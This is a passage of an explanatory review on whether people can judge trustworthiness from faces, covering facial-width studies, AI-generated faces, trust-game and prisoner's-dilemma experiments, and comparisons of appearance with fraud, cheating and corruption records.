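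Differences between photographs of the same person limit how much we could learn about character from one picture, even if appearance carried some information about it. Suppose a person's stable appearance and the particular photograph account for equal shares of the variance in average ratings, and that the stable part correlates at .20 with honesty while the photograph's part is unrelated to it. A large panel's average rating of one photograph would then correlate with honesty at .20 times the square root of one half, or about .14, and a typical single rater's judgment would correlate at about half that. If the panel rated 20 photographs of each person, the correlation between its average rating and honesty would rise to almost .20.

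Variation between photographs of the same person weakens the case for reading character from one image, but it doesn't rule out some accuracy. The variation might itself be informative, for example if friendly people smile in more of their pictures. Using neutral photographs removes differences in smiling, but they may be a poor sample of how someone usually looks. When Jenkins and colleagues had students rate how closely photographs resembled the celebrities in them, pictures with an open-mouthed smile averaged 4.34 out of 7 and neutral ones 3.87. The gap may be smaller for people who, unlike celebrities, don't smile for cameras as part of their work.

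### Facial width-to-height ratio

Bone structure varies much less than expression across pictures of the same person, so it is a more promising sign of stable character. The best-known candidate is the *facial width-to-height ratio*, the width of the face divided by the height of its upper part, from the upper lip to the brow. Some researchers proposed that testosterone influences both face shape and aggressive behavior. If so, the ratio would be a *valid* cue, meaning that it correlates with aggressive behavior.

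In *Valid facial cues to cooperation and trust*, Stirrat and Perrett (2010) used a trust game to test whether face width is a cue to trustworthiness. Men with wider faces were more likely to exploit a partner's trust, and other players were less likely to trust them. On this evidence, players were right to use the cue. But two years later Stirrat and Perrett reported that men with wider faces were more generous to their own group when they were thinking about competition with another group. If both findings are correct, a wide face can't be a simple sign of selfishness.

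In 2015, Geniole and colleagues pooled the available studies in *Evidence from Meta-Analyses of the Facial Width-to-Height Ratio as an Evolved Cue of Threat*. Among men, the ratio correlated at .16 with threatening behavior, a category that includes aggression and so is broader than cheating a partner in a game. It correlated at .46 with how threatening observers thought they looked. Squaring these correlations shows that the ratio accounts for under 3% of the variance in behavior and about 21% of the variance in impressions. Observers seemed to give the ratio far more weight than it deserved, even on the evidence most favourable to it.

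Studies with much larger samples later cast doubt on the link with behavior. In *Facial Width Does Not Predict Self-Reported Behavioral Tendencies*, Kosinski (2017) found no substantial link between the ratio and any of 55 psychological measures among more than 137,000 people. People may not report their own aggression or dishonesty truthfully, so this doesn't directly contradict a result about money in a trust game. But if the same hormone shaped both the face and behavior, some link should have appeared across so many people and measures. Wang and colleagues (2019) also argued that the ratio may not predict behavioral tendencies, and Jaeger and Jones cite both papers as counterarguments to the testosterone account.

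The evidence that people rely on the ratio has also weakened. In Jaeger and Jones's full model, a difference of one standard deviation in the ratio changed the predicted trustworthiness rating by only 0.002 points. The ratio predicted ratings no better when they analysed men and women separately. They suggest that it looked important in earlier experiments because those experiments held gender, race and age constant. Some also showed wide and narrow versions of the same face side by side, which draws attention to a difference that people might otherwise never notice.

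Lowering the brow by half a centimetre in the example above raises the ratio from 2 to about 2.15, with no change in the bones. A lower brow also makes a face look angry, so earlier studies could have attributed to the width of the face an effect that came from its angry appearance.

### Faces that belong to nobody

The computer faces in Oosterhof and Todorov's experiments were plainly artificial. Newer software learns from large collections of real faces and produces faces that pass for photographs. Nightingale and Farid (2022), in *AI-synthesized faces are indistinguishable from real faces and more trustworthy*, used 400 faces from StyleGAN2, a generator developed at Nvidia, and 400 real faces matched to them. People asked to tell which faces were real were right 48.2% of the time, slightly worse than guessing.

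Another 223 people each rated the trustworthiness of 128 of these faces from 1 to 7. Synthetic faces averaged 4.82 and real ones 4.48. The gap of 0.34 points is about half a standard deviation. In the photographs that Jaeger and Jones studied, a typical face differed from the average by slightly more, 0.41 points. Smiling can't easily explain the gap, because more of the real faces were smiling (65.5%, compared with 58.8%). Nightingale and Farid suggest that synthetic faces look more trustworthy because they are closer to an average face. They didn't test that explanation directly, and the size of the gap might differ with another generator or set of real photographs.

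Later experiments examined what people believe about a face as well as how it looks. In *AI Hyperrealism* (2023), Miller and colleagues found that people judged white synthetic faces to be human more often than photographs of white people, so viewers of such faces will often have no suspicion to offset a good impression. Suspicion does seem to lower trust. In *Are Natural Faces Merely Labelled as Artificial Trusted Less?* (2023), Liefooghe and colleagues showed people photographs of real faces and labelled some as artificial. Across five experiments, people rated those faces as less trustworthy on average, but the difference disappeared when each participant saw only one kind of label.

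## Economic games: predicting whether a stranger will cooperate

A face may look trustworthy because it faintly resembles a smile or because the photograph was taken at a good moment, and neither tells us much about what the person will do with someone else's money. Still, several experiments have found that players in economic games do slightly better than chance at picking cooperative partners from photographs alone. Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys (2013) reported five trust-game studies in *The modular nature of trustworthiness detection*. Players saw photographs of trustees and sent money more often to those who had returned money than to those who had kept it. Jaeger and colleagues, who ran the Zurich experiment, put the accuracy in these and similar studies at about 55%.

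Suppose a player who judges trustees with 55% accuracy meets 200 of them under the Zurich rules, and half return 20 francs while the other half return nothing. If she sends 10 francs to everyone, she breaks even. If she sends 10 francs only to the 100 who look trustworthy to her, 55 of them return 20 francs each, so she gets back 1,100 francs for the 1,000 she sent. Her profit is 100 francs, or half a franc for each of the 200 trustees she met. The correlation between her judgments and the trustees' behavior is .10.

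### A skill that works without thinking

Bonnefon and colleagues call this skill modular, meaning that it runs automatically on one kind of input and that people can't consciously inspect or steer it. In their studies, more intelligent players were no better at detecting trustworthiness, and detecting it took no effort. Players did worse when the photographs included hair and clothing. The researchers concluded that such pictures encourage people to rely on conscious judgment. A neat haircut or an expensive jacket gives a player something to reason about, and that reasoning may override a better intuition.

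If this theory is right, someone could choose partners slightly better than chance and still give worthless answers when asked which faces look honest. Studies that only collect ratings therefore can't refute it. But researchers can test its prediction that people should show some accuracy when they make decisions about cropped faces with money at stake.

The same three researchers later varied how long players saw each face. Players still did better than chance after 100 milliseconds, but not after 33. This fits the idea of a fast, intuitive process, as well as Willis and Todorov's finding that people's impressions after 100 milliseconds are much like those they form without a time limit.

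De Neys, Hopfensitz and Bonnefon (2015) described converging evidence that healthy adults can, to some extent, tell cooperators' faces from abusers' faces. Two of the studies they cited were their own, so the findings were less independent than they might appear. Another was Stirrat and Perrett's experiment on face width, a cue that studies with much larger samples have since called into question.

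### Reused photographs and conflicting results

Jaeger and colleagues point out that the studies by Bonnefon, Hopfensitz and De Neys used the same set of photographs. For two of the later studies, including the one with brief exposures, the researchers picked the faces that earlier participants had judged most accurately.

Among the four invented faces from the first section, Anna's ratings had no correlation with what the four people returned. Suppose a researcher keeps only B and D for the next experiment because judges got those two right. B looks more trustworthy than D to Anna, Ben and Carla, and B returned 20 francs while D returned nothing. Any new judge who shares their taste will be right every time, perhaps even after seeing the faces for only 100 milliseconds. The researcher would learn how quickly people form the shared impression, but the judges' accuracy would come from the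 researcher's choice of faces.

Selecting faces this way is reasonable for testing how exposure time changes accuracy, since accuracy can only drop if there is some to begin with. But it can't be used to estimate how accurately people judge strangers in general.

Studies with other photographs gave conflicting results. Tognetti and colleagues (2013) used pictures that included hair and found that people did better than chance with men's faces but not with women's. Bonnefon and colleagues had found higher accuracy for women's faces, and only when they cropped the hair out. Efferson and Vogt's *Viewing men's faces does not lead to accurate predictions of trustworthiness* (2013) reported that people did no better than chance. Efferson and Vogt also doubted on theoretical grounds that a facial sign of honesty could stay reliable, since selfish people with the same face would profit from it.

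When an effect appears only under certain conditions, and those conditions reverse from one study to the next, chance is a likely explanation. Suppose nobody can read trustworthiness from a face, and a researcher runs four separate tests, using cropped and uncropped pictures of men and of women. If the tests are independent and each has a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − .95⁴, or about 19%. A researcher who then reports that people can judge trustworthiness accurately from one kind of picture may be reporting a false positive.

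People may also have a small, real ability to predict cooperation from faces that depends on details nobody has identified yet. Both camps also faced the problem that the studies that found no effect had used statistical tests that can't provide evidence that an effect is absent.

### The Zurich experiment

Jaeger and colleagues designed their experiment to deal with these weaknesses, using new faces and new judges. Their 31 trustees, 14 of them women, had returned an average of 6.78 francs out of the 30 they would receive. Nine had returned nothing in any round. A trustor needs 10 francs back to break even, so anyone sending money to the group would lose money on average.

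The students still relied heavily on faces. For 75 of the students, the researchers had altered each face to look more or less trustworthy. On a trustworthiness scale from 1 to 7, the trustworthy-looking versions averaged 3.25 and the untrustworthy-looking ones 2.32. The odds that a student would send money were 2.70 times as high for the trustworthy-looking version of a face as for the untrustworthy-looking one. At that ratio, a student who sent money to the untrustworthy-looking version of a man 40% of the time would send it to the trustworthy-looking version 64% of the time.

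Yet their decisions had no detectable relationship with what the trustees returned. Among the 56 students who saw unaltered faces, a trustee who returned one standard deviation more (nearly 7 francs) had 1.05 times the odds of receiving money. The 95% interval ran from 0.89 to 1.23, which includes 1, the value for no relationship.

Jaeger and colleagues calculated a *Bayes factor* of 34.5, meaning that the data were 34.5 times as likely if trust was unrelated to actual trustworthiness as if the two were related.

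The size of that number depends a good deal on what counts as an observation. The method Jaeger and colleagues used penalizes the hypothesis that adds a relationship, and the penalty grows with the number of observations. For one added relationship, the result is roughly:

Bayes factor for no relationship = √*n* × *e*^(−*z*²/2)

Here *n* is the number of observations and *z* is the estimated effect divided by its standard error. With 1,736 decisions and a *z* of 0.64, the formula gives a Bayes factor of 41.7 × 0.81, or about 34. If we use the number of faces, 31, as *n* and keep *z* the same, the Bayes factor falls to about 4.5, which is only moderate evidence.

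The number of faces also limits what the experiment can rule out. With 31 people, a correlation near zero has a margin of error of about .35 in either direction. The Zurich results are therefore evidence against faces being a good guide to behavior in this game, but they can't exclude a face-level correlation of .10 or .20, which would be enough for a kernel of truth. Excluding a correlation that small would take many more faces, from many different sets.

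The students also earned no more than the imaginary player who sends money at random. The totals include the 10 francs at stake in each of the 31 rounds.

| Player | Francs earned over 31 rounds |
|---|---|
| Never sends money | 310 |
| Sends money at random, half the time | 260 |
| Students who saw unaltered faces (average) | 257 |
| Always sends money | 210 |

A better comparison than the random player is someone who sends money as often as the students did, in 54% of rounds, but without looking at the photographs. That person would expect to earn about 256 francs, so choosing partners by their faces gained the students about 1 franc over the whole session, which is well within the range of luck. They would have earned 53 francs more by never sending anything, but they couldn't have known this because they learned nothing about the trustees' behavior as they played.

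The students judged cropped faces with real money at stake, the main conditions under which Bonnefon and colleagues had found accuracy. A defender of the modular theory could still object that the students weren't relying on intuition, because in every round they also stated how much they expected the trustee to return and how confident they were. Answering those questions may have prompted the conscious reasoning that, according to the theory, spoils detection.

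### Paying people to predict

In the second Zurich study, 266 other students earned money for accurate guesses, so they wouldn't hide any ability to tell who was trustworthy just to be polite. Of them, 174 saw cropped faces and 92 saw the full photographs.

Neither group could tell from the photographs how much a trustee had returned. Students who saw cropped faces guessed only about 0.04 francs higher for a trustee who had returned nearly 7 francs more. Among students who saw the full photographs, the estimated relationship between guesses and actual returns was slightly negative. Guesses were no more accurate for men's faces than for women's, so neither of the earlier patterns reappeared. Students who felt sure of their guesses were no more accurate than those who didn't.

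In the first study, however, when students rated the faces after playing, they gave slightly higher ratings to trustees who had returned more. Ratings rose by 0.08 points on the 7-point scale for each standard deviation increase in returns. This was statistically significant, but the Bayes factor still favoured no relationship by about 10 to 1. In the second study, where different students rated the same faces, the relationship was not significant.

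Both studies used young people from one university, and all the faces had neutral expressions. Jaeger and colleagues caution that people might judge more accurately if they saw a wider range of faces or more than a still picture.

Wilson and Eckel (2024) report a similar test from the United States in *Attributions of Trust and Trustworthiness*. They took photographs and decisions from earlier trust games and paid people to guess how the players had behaved, both as trustors and as trustees. The guesses were not very accurate, and the errors followed a pattern. According to Rice University's *Can you judge trustworthiness based on looks?*, gender, skin colour and attractiveness swayed people's guesses.

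Errors that follow stereotypes are harder to fix than random ones, because averaging many guesses doesn't remove a mistake that most people share.

A judge can also beat chance by relying on a stereotype that happens to be right. If the women in a sample returned more money than the men, a judge who trusted only the women would do better than chance, and would do just as well with the word "man" or "woman" in place of each photograph. Some of the accuracy in game studies could come from this kind of knowledge about groups, which doesn't help a judge tell which of two women is more trustworthy.

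In *The role of facial cues in signalling cooperativeness is limited and nuanced*, Lohse, Sanches Pages and Turiegano (2024) had participants play the prisoner's dilemma, then predict from photographs which people in an earlier study had cooperated. The predictions were only marginally better than guessing.

This experiment also tested the argument about intuition by making some participants answer quickly and others wait. If conscious thought impairs detection, those who answered quickly should have been more accurate. Overall, the two groups did not detectably differ. Participants under time pressure did identify male cooperators more accurately, but that effect was confined to one subgroup, like the earlier effects that had failed to recur.

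Lohse and colleagues also found that participants were better at spotting people who behaved as they did. This could happen even if nobody learned anything from the faces. Suppose cooperative people expect others to cooperate, and guess "cooperate" for 70% of the photographs regardless of what they see. They will correctly identify 70% of the cooperators but only 30% of the defectors. Selfish people who guess "defect" 70% of the time will show the opposite pattern, so each group will appear to be better at recognizing people like themselves.

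### Some faces are easier to judge

For one of the most recent studies, Hopfensitz, who co-wrote the early positive studies, joined three economists from the other side of the dispute, who had found no accuracy in judgments from photographs. They circulated the results as a working paper, *Detecting trustworthiness in strangers* (Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and colleagues, 2025), and published them in *Theory and Decision* in July 2026.

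SKEMA Business School's *Can we tell whether a stranger is trustworthy* (2026) describes an experiment in which 357 participants in Paris, Lyon and Nice predicted from neutral portraits how strangers had behaved in a game played for money. They were right close to 50% of the time. The experiment used two independent sets of pictures, so a few odd faces are less likely to explain the result.

Some portraits drew more correct predictions than others. Shared taste in faces would produce this variation on its own, so it doesn't show that first impressions contain a kernel of truth. Suppose 70% of people trust the face of one generous woman and 30% trust the face of one generous man. Most people will be right about her and wrong about him, and their average accuracy will be 50%. Someone looking at a new face can't tell whether the common impression of it is right.

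Zylbersztejn and colleagues conclude that detecting trustworthiness from a face is not an ability. A real ability would produce stable differences between people, so those who judged one batch of faces well would tend to judge the next batch well too. Without that stability, a high score was probably luck. The lack of stable differences counts against the claim in *The modular nature of trustworthiness detection* that everyone has the skill in equal measure, but only when combined with the average score. A small skill shared equally would produce no stable differences, but it would raise the average above 50%.

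### Video and recorded promises

People judging a stranger can usually see them move and hear them speak, which might reveal more than a single neutral portrait. *Can We Detect Cooperators by Looking at Their Face?* (2017), a review of the game studies by Hopfensitz, de Neys and Bonnefon, concluded that people can detect cooperators with small but real accuracy after meeting other players or watching clips of them, but have more difficulty with pictures.

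Movement alone doesn't seem to help people predict behavior. Van Leeuwen and colleagues (2018) studied the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split a sum and the other accepts or rejects the offer. If the second player rejects it, neither gets anything. People predicted the second player's behavior with some success from neutral photographs, but not from silent videos of the same neutral faces.

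Zylbersztejn, Babutsidze and Hanaki (2019) describe that result in *Preferences for observable information in a strategic setting* and ran an experiment that separates the effect of seeing more of a person from the effect of hearing what the person says about the game. They used recordings of 41 trustees in Nice who had played a variant of the trust game:

1. The trustor either stays out, in which case both players get 5 euros, or goes in.
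2. If the trustor goes in, the trustee decides whether to roll a die.
3. If the trustee rolls, the trustee gets 10 euros. The trustor gets 12 euros with a probability of five in six and nothing otherwise.
4. If the trustee doesn't roll, the trustee gets 14 euros and the trustor gets nothing.

Rolling the die costs the trustee 4 euros and gives the trustor 10 on average. A trustor who ends up with nothing can't tell whether the trustee was selfish or the roll was unlucky, just as a client may not know whether an adviser was lazy or the market was bad.

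Before learning the rules, each trustee posed for a photograph and read aloud from a printer manual with a neutral expression. After learning them, trustees had about two minutes to prepare a short statement, which they delivered in front of six trustors. In Lyon, 132 people later predicted whether trustees had rolled. Each person made 20 predictions from one kind of material and was paid for two of them, receiving 10 euros for each correct answer and 2 euros for each wrong one.

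| Material shown | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Photograph | 48.2% |
| Video of the trustee reading the manual, with sound | 48.4% |
| Video of the trustee's statement to the trustors | 55.4% |

Viewers predicted no more accurately from half a minute of face, voice and movement than from a photograph. They were about seven percentage points more accurate with the statement, and promises seem to explain much of that gain. About half of the trustees promised to roll. Viewers predicted a roll for 64% of the recordings with a promise and 46% of those without one, and their predictions were correct for 59% of the recordings with a promise and 52% of those without.

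However, viewers could have done better by predicting a roll every time, because 61% of the trustees had rolled. The viewers didn't know this base rate, and they predicted too few rolls.

Even someone who made the best possible use of the promises would have done no better than that. Of the 21 trustees who promised to roll, 15 did, compared with 10 of the 20 who made no promise. Predicting a roll after every promise, and no roll otherwise, would have been correct for 25 of the 41 trustees, which is also 61%. With so few trustees, the apparent link between promising and rolling could be partly luck.

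Other studies suggest that the timing of the recording matters. Zylbersztejn and colleagues cite Verplaetse and colleagues (2007), who found that photographs taken while players were deciding in a prisoner's dilemma were more helpful for predicting cooperation than those taken in a neutral setting. An expression at that moment may show what someone is thinking about the game, so the finding is weak evidence about whether their features at rest reveal a lasting trait.

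### Conversation before a prisoner's dilemma

People predict a stranger's cooperation most accurately after the two have talked. In an experiment by Frank, Gilovich and Regan (1993), groups of three strangers talked for 30 minutes, knowing that they would then play a prisoner's dilemma. Each player afterwards predicted what the other two would do, and the predictions were better than chance. Players who intended to defect had a reason to hide it, since they would earn most if their partners cooperated.

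In *We can see inside*, Sparks, Burleigh and Barclay (2016) combined this experiment with five others of the same kind, three of which were their own. Together, the six studies had about 700 participants, who talked for 10 to 30 minutes in groups of two to four.

The measure of accuracy was an odds ratio, which is the odds of predicting cooperation when the partner cooperates, divided by the odds of predicting it when the partner defects. A ratio of 1 means the predictions are unrelated to what partners do. This measure suits the comparison because predicting cooperation every time can't alone produce a high score.

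The combined odds ratio was 2.19, with a 95% interval from 1.34 to 3.57. If half of all players cooperated and half were predicted to cooperate, an odds ratio of 2.19 would mean that about 60% of predictions were correct.

But the results varied widely between studies. Sparks and colleagues found no accuracy in their first study (an odds ratio of 0.90), some in their second (2.19) and much more in their third (4.00). The third was unusual because players would learn each other's decisions afterwards, which gave them a reason to act as they had led others to expect. Without the third study, the combined odds ratio was 1.99. A few participants already knew each other, but Sparks and colleagues found little sign that this explained the result.

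We can put the other studies on the same scale. For the early photograph studies, we calculated the odds ratio by assuming that half of the trustees were trustworthy and that players trusted half of all trustees. The other ratios we calculated come from how often viewers in Lyon predicted a roll for trustees who had rolled and for those who hadn't.

| What the judge had to go on | Odds ratio | Correct predictions |
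|---|---|---|
| Photograph, early trust-game studies | 1.49 | about 55% |
| Photograph, Lyon | 0.93 | 48.2% |
| Neutral video with sound, Lyon | 0.93 | 48.4% |
| Recorded statement, Lyon | 1.43 | 55.4% |
| Conversation, six studies combined | 2.19 | about 60%, if half cooperate |

The games, participants and payments differed between rows, so small gaps mean little. Accuracy was higher after conversation, but this is hard to attribute to the face because talking adds several other kinds of information.

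Players can discuss the game, make promises, ask questions and notice evasive answers. A few announce that they will defect. Sparks and colleagues excluded these players because their partners always believed them, so including them would have raised the accuracy further.

Conversation can also change what people do. Two players who get on well may both decide to cooperate, and each may then correctly predict that the other will. In that case, they are partly predicting the effect of their own conversation. Someone who judges a trustee from a photograph cannot influence the trustee's decision, because the trustee made it without meeting them.

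If this is right, people who only watch a conversation should do worse than those who take part, and a chat unrelated to the game should help less. Sparks and colleagues cite several studies that fit both expectations, including Manson, Gervais and Kline's (2013) *Defectors cannot be detected during "small talk" with strangers*. Sparks and colleagues also suggest another possible reason, that people who don't expect a game may form accurate impressions of something other than cooperativeness. Either way, people can't reliably tell after half an hour with a stranger whether the stranger will cooperate, unless both know what is at stake.

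### What people will pay to see a face

Although photographs add so little, Eckel and Petrie (2011) found that many people in a trust game would pay to see a picture of their partner. In the last of the five studies by Bonnefon and colleagues, most people preferred to decide from pictures that included hair and clothing, the kind that had made players less accurate.

In their second experiment, Zylbersztejn and colleagues ruled out curiosity as an explanation for both findings. People may enjoy looking at a stranger, so participants saw the material whether or not they had to make a prediction. The 145 participants named the smallest sum they would accept instead of making a paid prediction with each kind of material and with none. A correct prediction earned 100 points and a wrong one 20, with 10 points worth one euro.

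The computer then drew a sum at random. If the sum was at least as high as a participant's price, the participant received it. Otherwise, they had to make the prediction. Under this rule, participants do best by stating their true price, because it affects only whether they sell, not how much they get. Someone who would accept 50 points but asks for 80 would lose out if the computer drew 70.

| Material for the prediction | Average price to give it up, in points | Average belief about accuracy | Actual accuracy |
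|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.2 | not asked | not measured |
| Photograph | 55.0 | 47% | 48% |
| Neutral video | 57.4 | 53% | 48% |
| Statement | 71.5 | 70% | 55% |

Guessing by tossing a coin would earn 60 points on average. Participants asked for less than that to give up a prediction made with no material, probably because many people prefer a certain sum to a gamble. It is therefore more useful to compare the amounts they asked for with each other than with 60. Participants wanted 6.8 points more to give up a prediction made with a photograph than one made without, although photographs had not helped people in the first experiment tell who had rolled.

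Participants also overvalued the statement. Each additional percentage point of accuracy was worth 0.8 points, because a correct answer earned 80 points more than a wrong one. The statement raised accuracy by 7.2 percentage points compared with the photograph, so it was worth about 5.7 points more. Participants valued it at 16.5 points more, nearly three times the actual difference. They still ranked the materials sensibly, putting the statement well above the other two.

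Participants wanted to be paid extra to give up a photograph, even though they believed, on average, that people who saw photographs had been right only 47% of the time. They may have thought they were better than others at reading faces. Zylbersztejn and colleagues acknowledge that they couldn't test this, because they asked participants only how well other people had done.

The 2026 study again found that people placed too much value on seeing a face. In a statement published by SKEMA Business School, Babutsidze suggests that seeing a face can make people feel better informed even when it doesn't improve their judgment. An employer who feels this way might prefer a brief look at an applicant to a reference from someone who has worked with them, even though only the reference describes the applicant's past behavior.

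## Cheating tests and public records: faces compared with real conduct

Economic games can't show whether faces predict outright dishonesty better than they predict sharing, because a trustee who keeps all the money has broken no rule. In *Accuracy and Consensus in Judgments of Trustworthiness From Faces* (2013), Rule, Krendl and colleagues compared ratings of how trustworthy people looked with whether those people had committed fraud or war crimes, or cheated on a test. In every comparison, raters agreed to some extent about who looked trustworthy, but their ratings didn't match what the people had done.

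### Executives, soldiers and students

In a study of fraud, Rule and colleagues matched photographs of 15 convicted business executives, taken before arrest or indictment, with photographs of 15 executives of the same rank, either the criminals' successors or people at competing companies. Fifty students, who didn't know the men were executives, rated how trustworthy each one looked from 1 to 7. The criminals averaged 3.85 and the others 3.97, which is not a significant difference. Rule and colleagues point out that some of the others may have been just as dishonest but never got caught. Executives also need the confidence of boards and investors, so men who look untrustworthy may rarely get the job.

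The military comparison involved 25 American servicemen convicted of war crimes, such as murder or mistreating prisoners, and 25 Purple Heart recipients matched for rank and race. The criminals averaged 4.01 and the medal recipients 4.12, again not a significant difference. The comparison is weaker than it sounds because soldiers receive the Purple Heart for being wounded or killed by the enemy, which is little evidence of their honesty.

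The third test concerned a more common kind of dishonesty. Rule and colleagues photographed 46 students with neutral expressions and gave them about 40 minutes of unrelated tasks. Each student then had five minutes to answer questions from a graduate admissions test, with $100 promised to whoever got the most right. An experimenter watching through a one-way mirror saw 26 of the 46 keep working after a kitchen timer rang to mark the end of the five minutes.

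Fifty students at another university rated the photographs. Their average trustworthiness ratings correlated at .06 with whether the photographed student had cheated and at .02 with how long that student kept working.

| People compared | Faces | Correlation between two raters | Average correlation between one rater's judgments and conduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executives, convicted of fraud or not | 30 | .10 | .04 |
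| Servicemen, war criminals or Purple Heart holders | 50 | .19 | .04 |
| Students, cheated or not | 46 | .20 | .00 |

The same raters did better with other traits of the same 46 students. Their average ratings of extraversion correlated at .30 with the students' self-reported extraversion, and their ratings of intelligence correlated at .28 with scores on the test, although the second result narrowly missed statistical significance. These results make it less likely that the raters were simply poor at reading faces or that the photographs held too little information.

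Raters often take "trustworthy" to mean friendly. To test whether this explained the failure, Rule and colleagues asked another 31 students how likely each person was to cheat on a test. These ratings correlated at .52 with the trustworthiness ratings and were no better at predicting who had cheated.

Rule and colleagues report that their tests had a 99% chance of detecting an effect as large as those in earlier studies, but that figure treats the 50 raters as the sample. With only 46 faces, the correlation has a margin of error of about ±.29. The cheating test, like the Zurich experiment, is therefore evidence against a strong link but not against a weak one.

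### What the amygdala responds to

People might still react unconsciously to a cheater's face, as the theory of automatic trustworthiness detection suggests. Rule and colleagues looked for such a reaction in the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain that responds to emotionally important sights. They scanned women as they viewed each of the 46 faces for two seconds and judged only whether it was symmetrical. The analysis covered 14 of the women.

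The amygdala responded more strongly to faces that the earlier raters had judged very trustworthy or very untrustworthy than to faces in between. It responded no differently to cheaters than to students who had stopped at the bell. With so few participants, and each face shown only once, the scans could have missed a small difference. Even so, amygdala activity in response to "trustworthy" faces is evidence only of a response to how they look, unless the study also measured how the people behaved.

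### Studies that found a link

Several earlier studies reported that dishonest people look less trustworthy. Rule and colleagues summarize one by Bond, Berry and Omar (1994), in which people who were more willing to take part in experiments involving deception looked less trustworthy than those who were less willing. The two groups differed by 0.42 standard deviations, equivalent to a correlation of about .21 if the groups were of equal size. However, agreeing to such an experiment is an odd measure of dishonesty, since someone might do it to be helpful.

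Porter and colleagues (2008) found a larger difference, 0.78 standard deviations, between America's Most Wanted and people who had received honours such as the Nobel Peace Prize. Todorov and colleagues criticized this comparison for mixing kinds of photograph, and Rule and colleagues tested that criticism. They found a police mug shot and a media photograph of each of 38 minor celebrities who had been arrested. Some participants rated the mug shots alongside pictures of 38 Nobel laureates, while others rated the media photographs alongside the same laureates.

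| Pictures of the celebrities | Average rating, celebrities | Average rating, laureates |
|---|---|---|
| Mug shots | 3.13 | 4.23 |
| Media photographs | 4.02 | 3.96 |

The laureates looked much more trustworthy than the celebrities when the celebrities were shown in mug shots, but not when they were shown in media photographs. The same men were rated 0.89 points more trustworthy in the media photographs than in the mug shots. The laureates also looked more trustworthy when shown among mug shots. So the kind of photograph alone could have produced the difference that Porter and colleagues found.

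Zebrowitz and colleagues (1996) used photographs of the same people at different ages and compared how honest they looked with clinicians' assessments of their honesty. Rule and colleagues report that the two did not correspond overall. They also report that, among women, lower honesty predicted a more trustworthy appearance later in life, as if some had learned to look honest. There were hints that honest men came to look more honest over time. If the link does run in opposite directions for men and women, the same rule for judging honesty from faces would not work for both.

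*Adults’ facial impressions of children’s niceness, but not shyness, show modest accuracy* (Collova, Sutherland and colleagues, 2020) avoids relying on a single photograph by using five everyday pictures of each of 86 children aged 4 to 11. The children's parents answered questions about how they behaved. Strangers' impressions of niceness were modestly accurate across different pictures of a child, but their impressions of shyness were not accurate.

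But the parents supplied both the pictures and the answers. A mother who thinks her son is sweet-natured may send in pictures where he looks it, and strangers' impressions would then reflect her opinion of him. Collova and colleagues also cite Li and colleagues (2017), who found that adults' impressions of how trustworthy children looked predicted the children's trustworthiness a year later.

### Living up to a face

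If trustworthy-looking people do behave a little better, the obvious explanation is that something inborn shapes both the face and the character. Slepian and Ames (2016), in *Internalized Impressions*, propose another:

1. Most people find a certain face untrustworthy.
2. Its owner gets treated accordingly for years, in small ways, such as whether strangers smile back, and in large ones, such as who gets a job.
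3. The owner comes to expect distrust.
4. Someone who expects distrust intends to behave less honestly, and does.

The same steps could make a person with a trustworthy face more honest. This is a *self-fulfilling prophecy*, an expectation that brings about the behavior it predicts.

Distrust based on a person's face could produce a real correlation between looking untrustworthy and being dishonest. Suppose two boys have the same temperament, but one has a mouth that turns down at the corners. Shopkeepers watch him and teachers doubt his excuses. By the age of 30 he sees little point in being honest when nobody gives him credit for it, and he lies more than the other man does. A researcher who tested both men would correctly find that the one with the less trustworthy face was less trustworthy. But the difference would come from how people had treated him, so if the boys had been born with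 each other's faces, the other one would have grown up to lie more.

Slepian and Ames tested their account with a class of MBA students. They photographed the students with neutral expressions, and 30 people online rated how trustworthy each one looked. Two days later, the students played a game in pairs:

1. Each player privately draws a card marked "high" or "low" and decides whether to tell the truth about it or lie.
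2. Both announce their cards, then spend two or three minutes trying to convince each other.
3. Each privately decides whether to trust the other.
4. A player who is trusted earns 10 points for having told the truth and 20 for having lied. A player who isn't trusted earns nothing for the claim.
5. Trusting a truthful partner earns 10 points, and trusting a liar costs 20. Distrusting a partner earns and costs nothing.

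The 90 students in the analysis each played against ten classmates, which gave 900 decisions to lie or tell the truth. They told the truth 62% of the time. The correlation between how trustworthy a student's face looked and how often the student told the truth was .22. With 90 people, the 95% confidence interval runs from about .01 to .41, so the correlation could be substantial or close to zero.

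Before playing, the students had predicted how often others would trust them and how often they would be honest. Students whose faces looked one point more trustworthy expected to be trusted 7.3 percentage points more often. Each extra point of expected trust went with 0.685 points more intended honesty, and each point of intended honesty with 0.805 points more actual honesty. Multiplying the three gives the effect of the whole chain:

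7.3 × 0.685 × 0.805 = 4.0 percentage points

Students whose faces looked one point more trustworthy told the truth 12.4 percentage points more often. The chain from expectations to intentions to behavior explains about a third of this link.

If a player has a probability *p* of being trusted, telling the truth earns 10*p* points on average and lying earns 20*p*. Lying therefore gains a player 10*p* points, which is most for players who expect others to trust them. Players who cared only about points would have lied more if their faces looked honest. Players with honest-looking faces lied less, which fits the idea that people try to live up to others' expectations.

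The experiment didn't show that expectations cause honesty. The students reported their expectations and intentions at the same time, so some may have expected to be trusted because they planned to be honest. They were also classmates, and some may have expected trust because of how they had behaved during the course. Slepian and Ames found that the link between faces and honesty wasn't explained by how well players knew each other, but this doesn't show where the expectations came from. They suggest changing what people expect to see whether their honesty changes too. The whole account also depends on the years of treatment in step 2, which nobody measured.

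If this account is right, the link between face and conduct should be weak in early childhood and grow as people keep reacting to the child's face. The modest accuracy for children aged 4 to 11 doesn't settle this, because adults have already been reacting to a seven-year-old's face for years, and the inborn explanation also predicts accuracy at that age.

### Officials convicted of corruption

A face could also affect which opportunities for dishonesty a person gets and whether anyone finds out. Both possibilities matter in *Inferring Whether Officials Are Corruptible From Looking At Their Faces* (Lin, Adolphs and Alvarez, 2018), which provides some of the strongest evidence that faces are related to serious misconduct.

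*Understanding how people make trait attributions from faces* (Lin, 2019), a doctoral thesis that includes the study, describes the first experiment. The experiment used photographs of 72 white male politicians, all smiling. Half had been convicted of corruption in office, such as bribery or embezzlement. The other half had clean records, held the same offices in the same states, and were of similar age. Eighty-two Americans saw each face for a second and rated how corruptible, dishonest, selfish, trustworthy and generous it looked. They didn't know that any of the men had been convicted.

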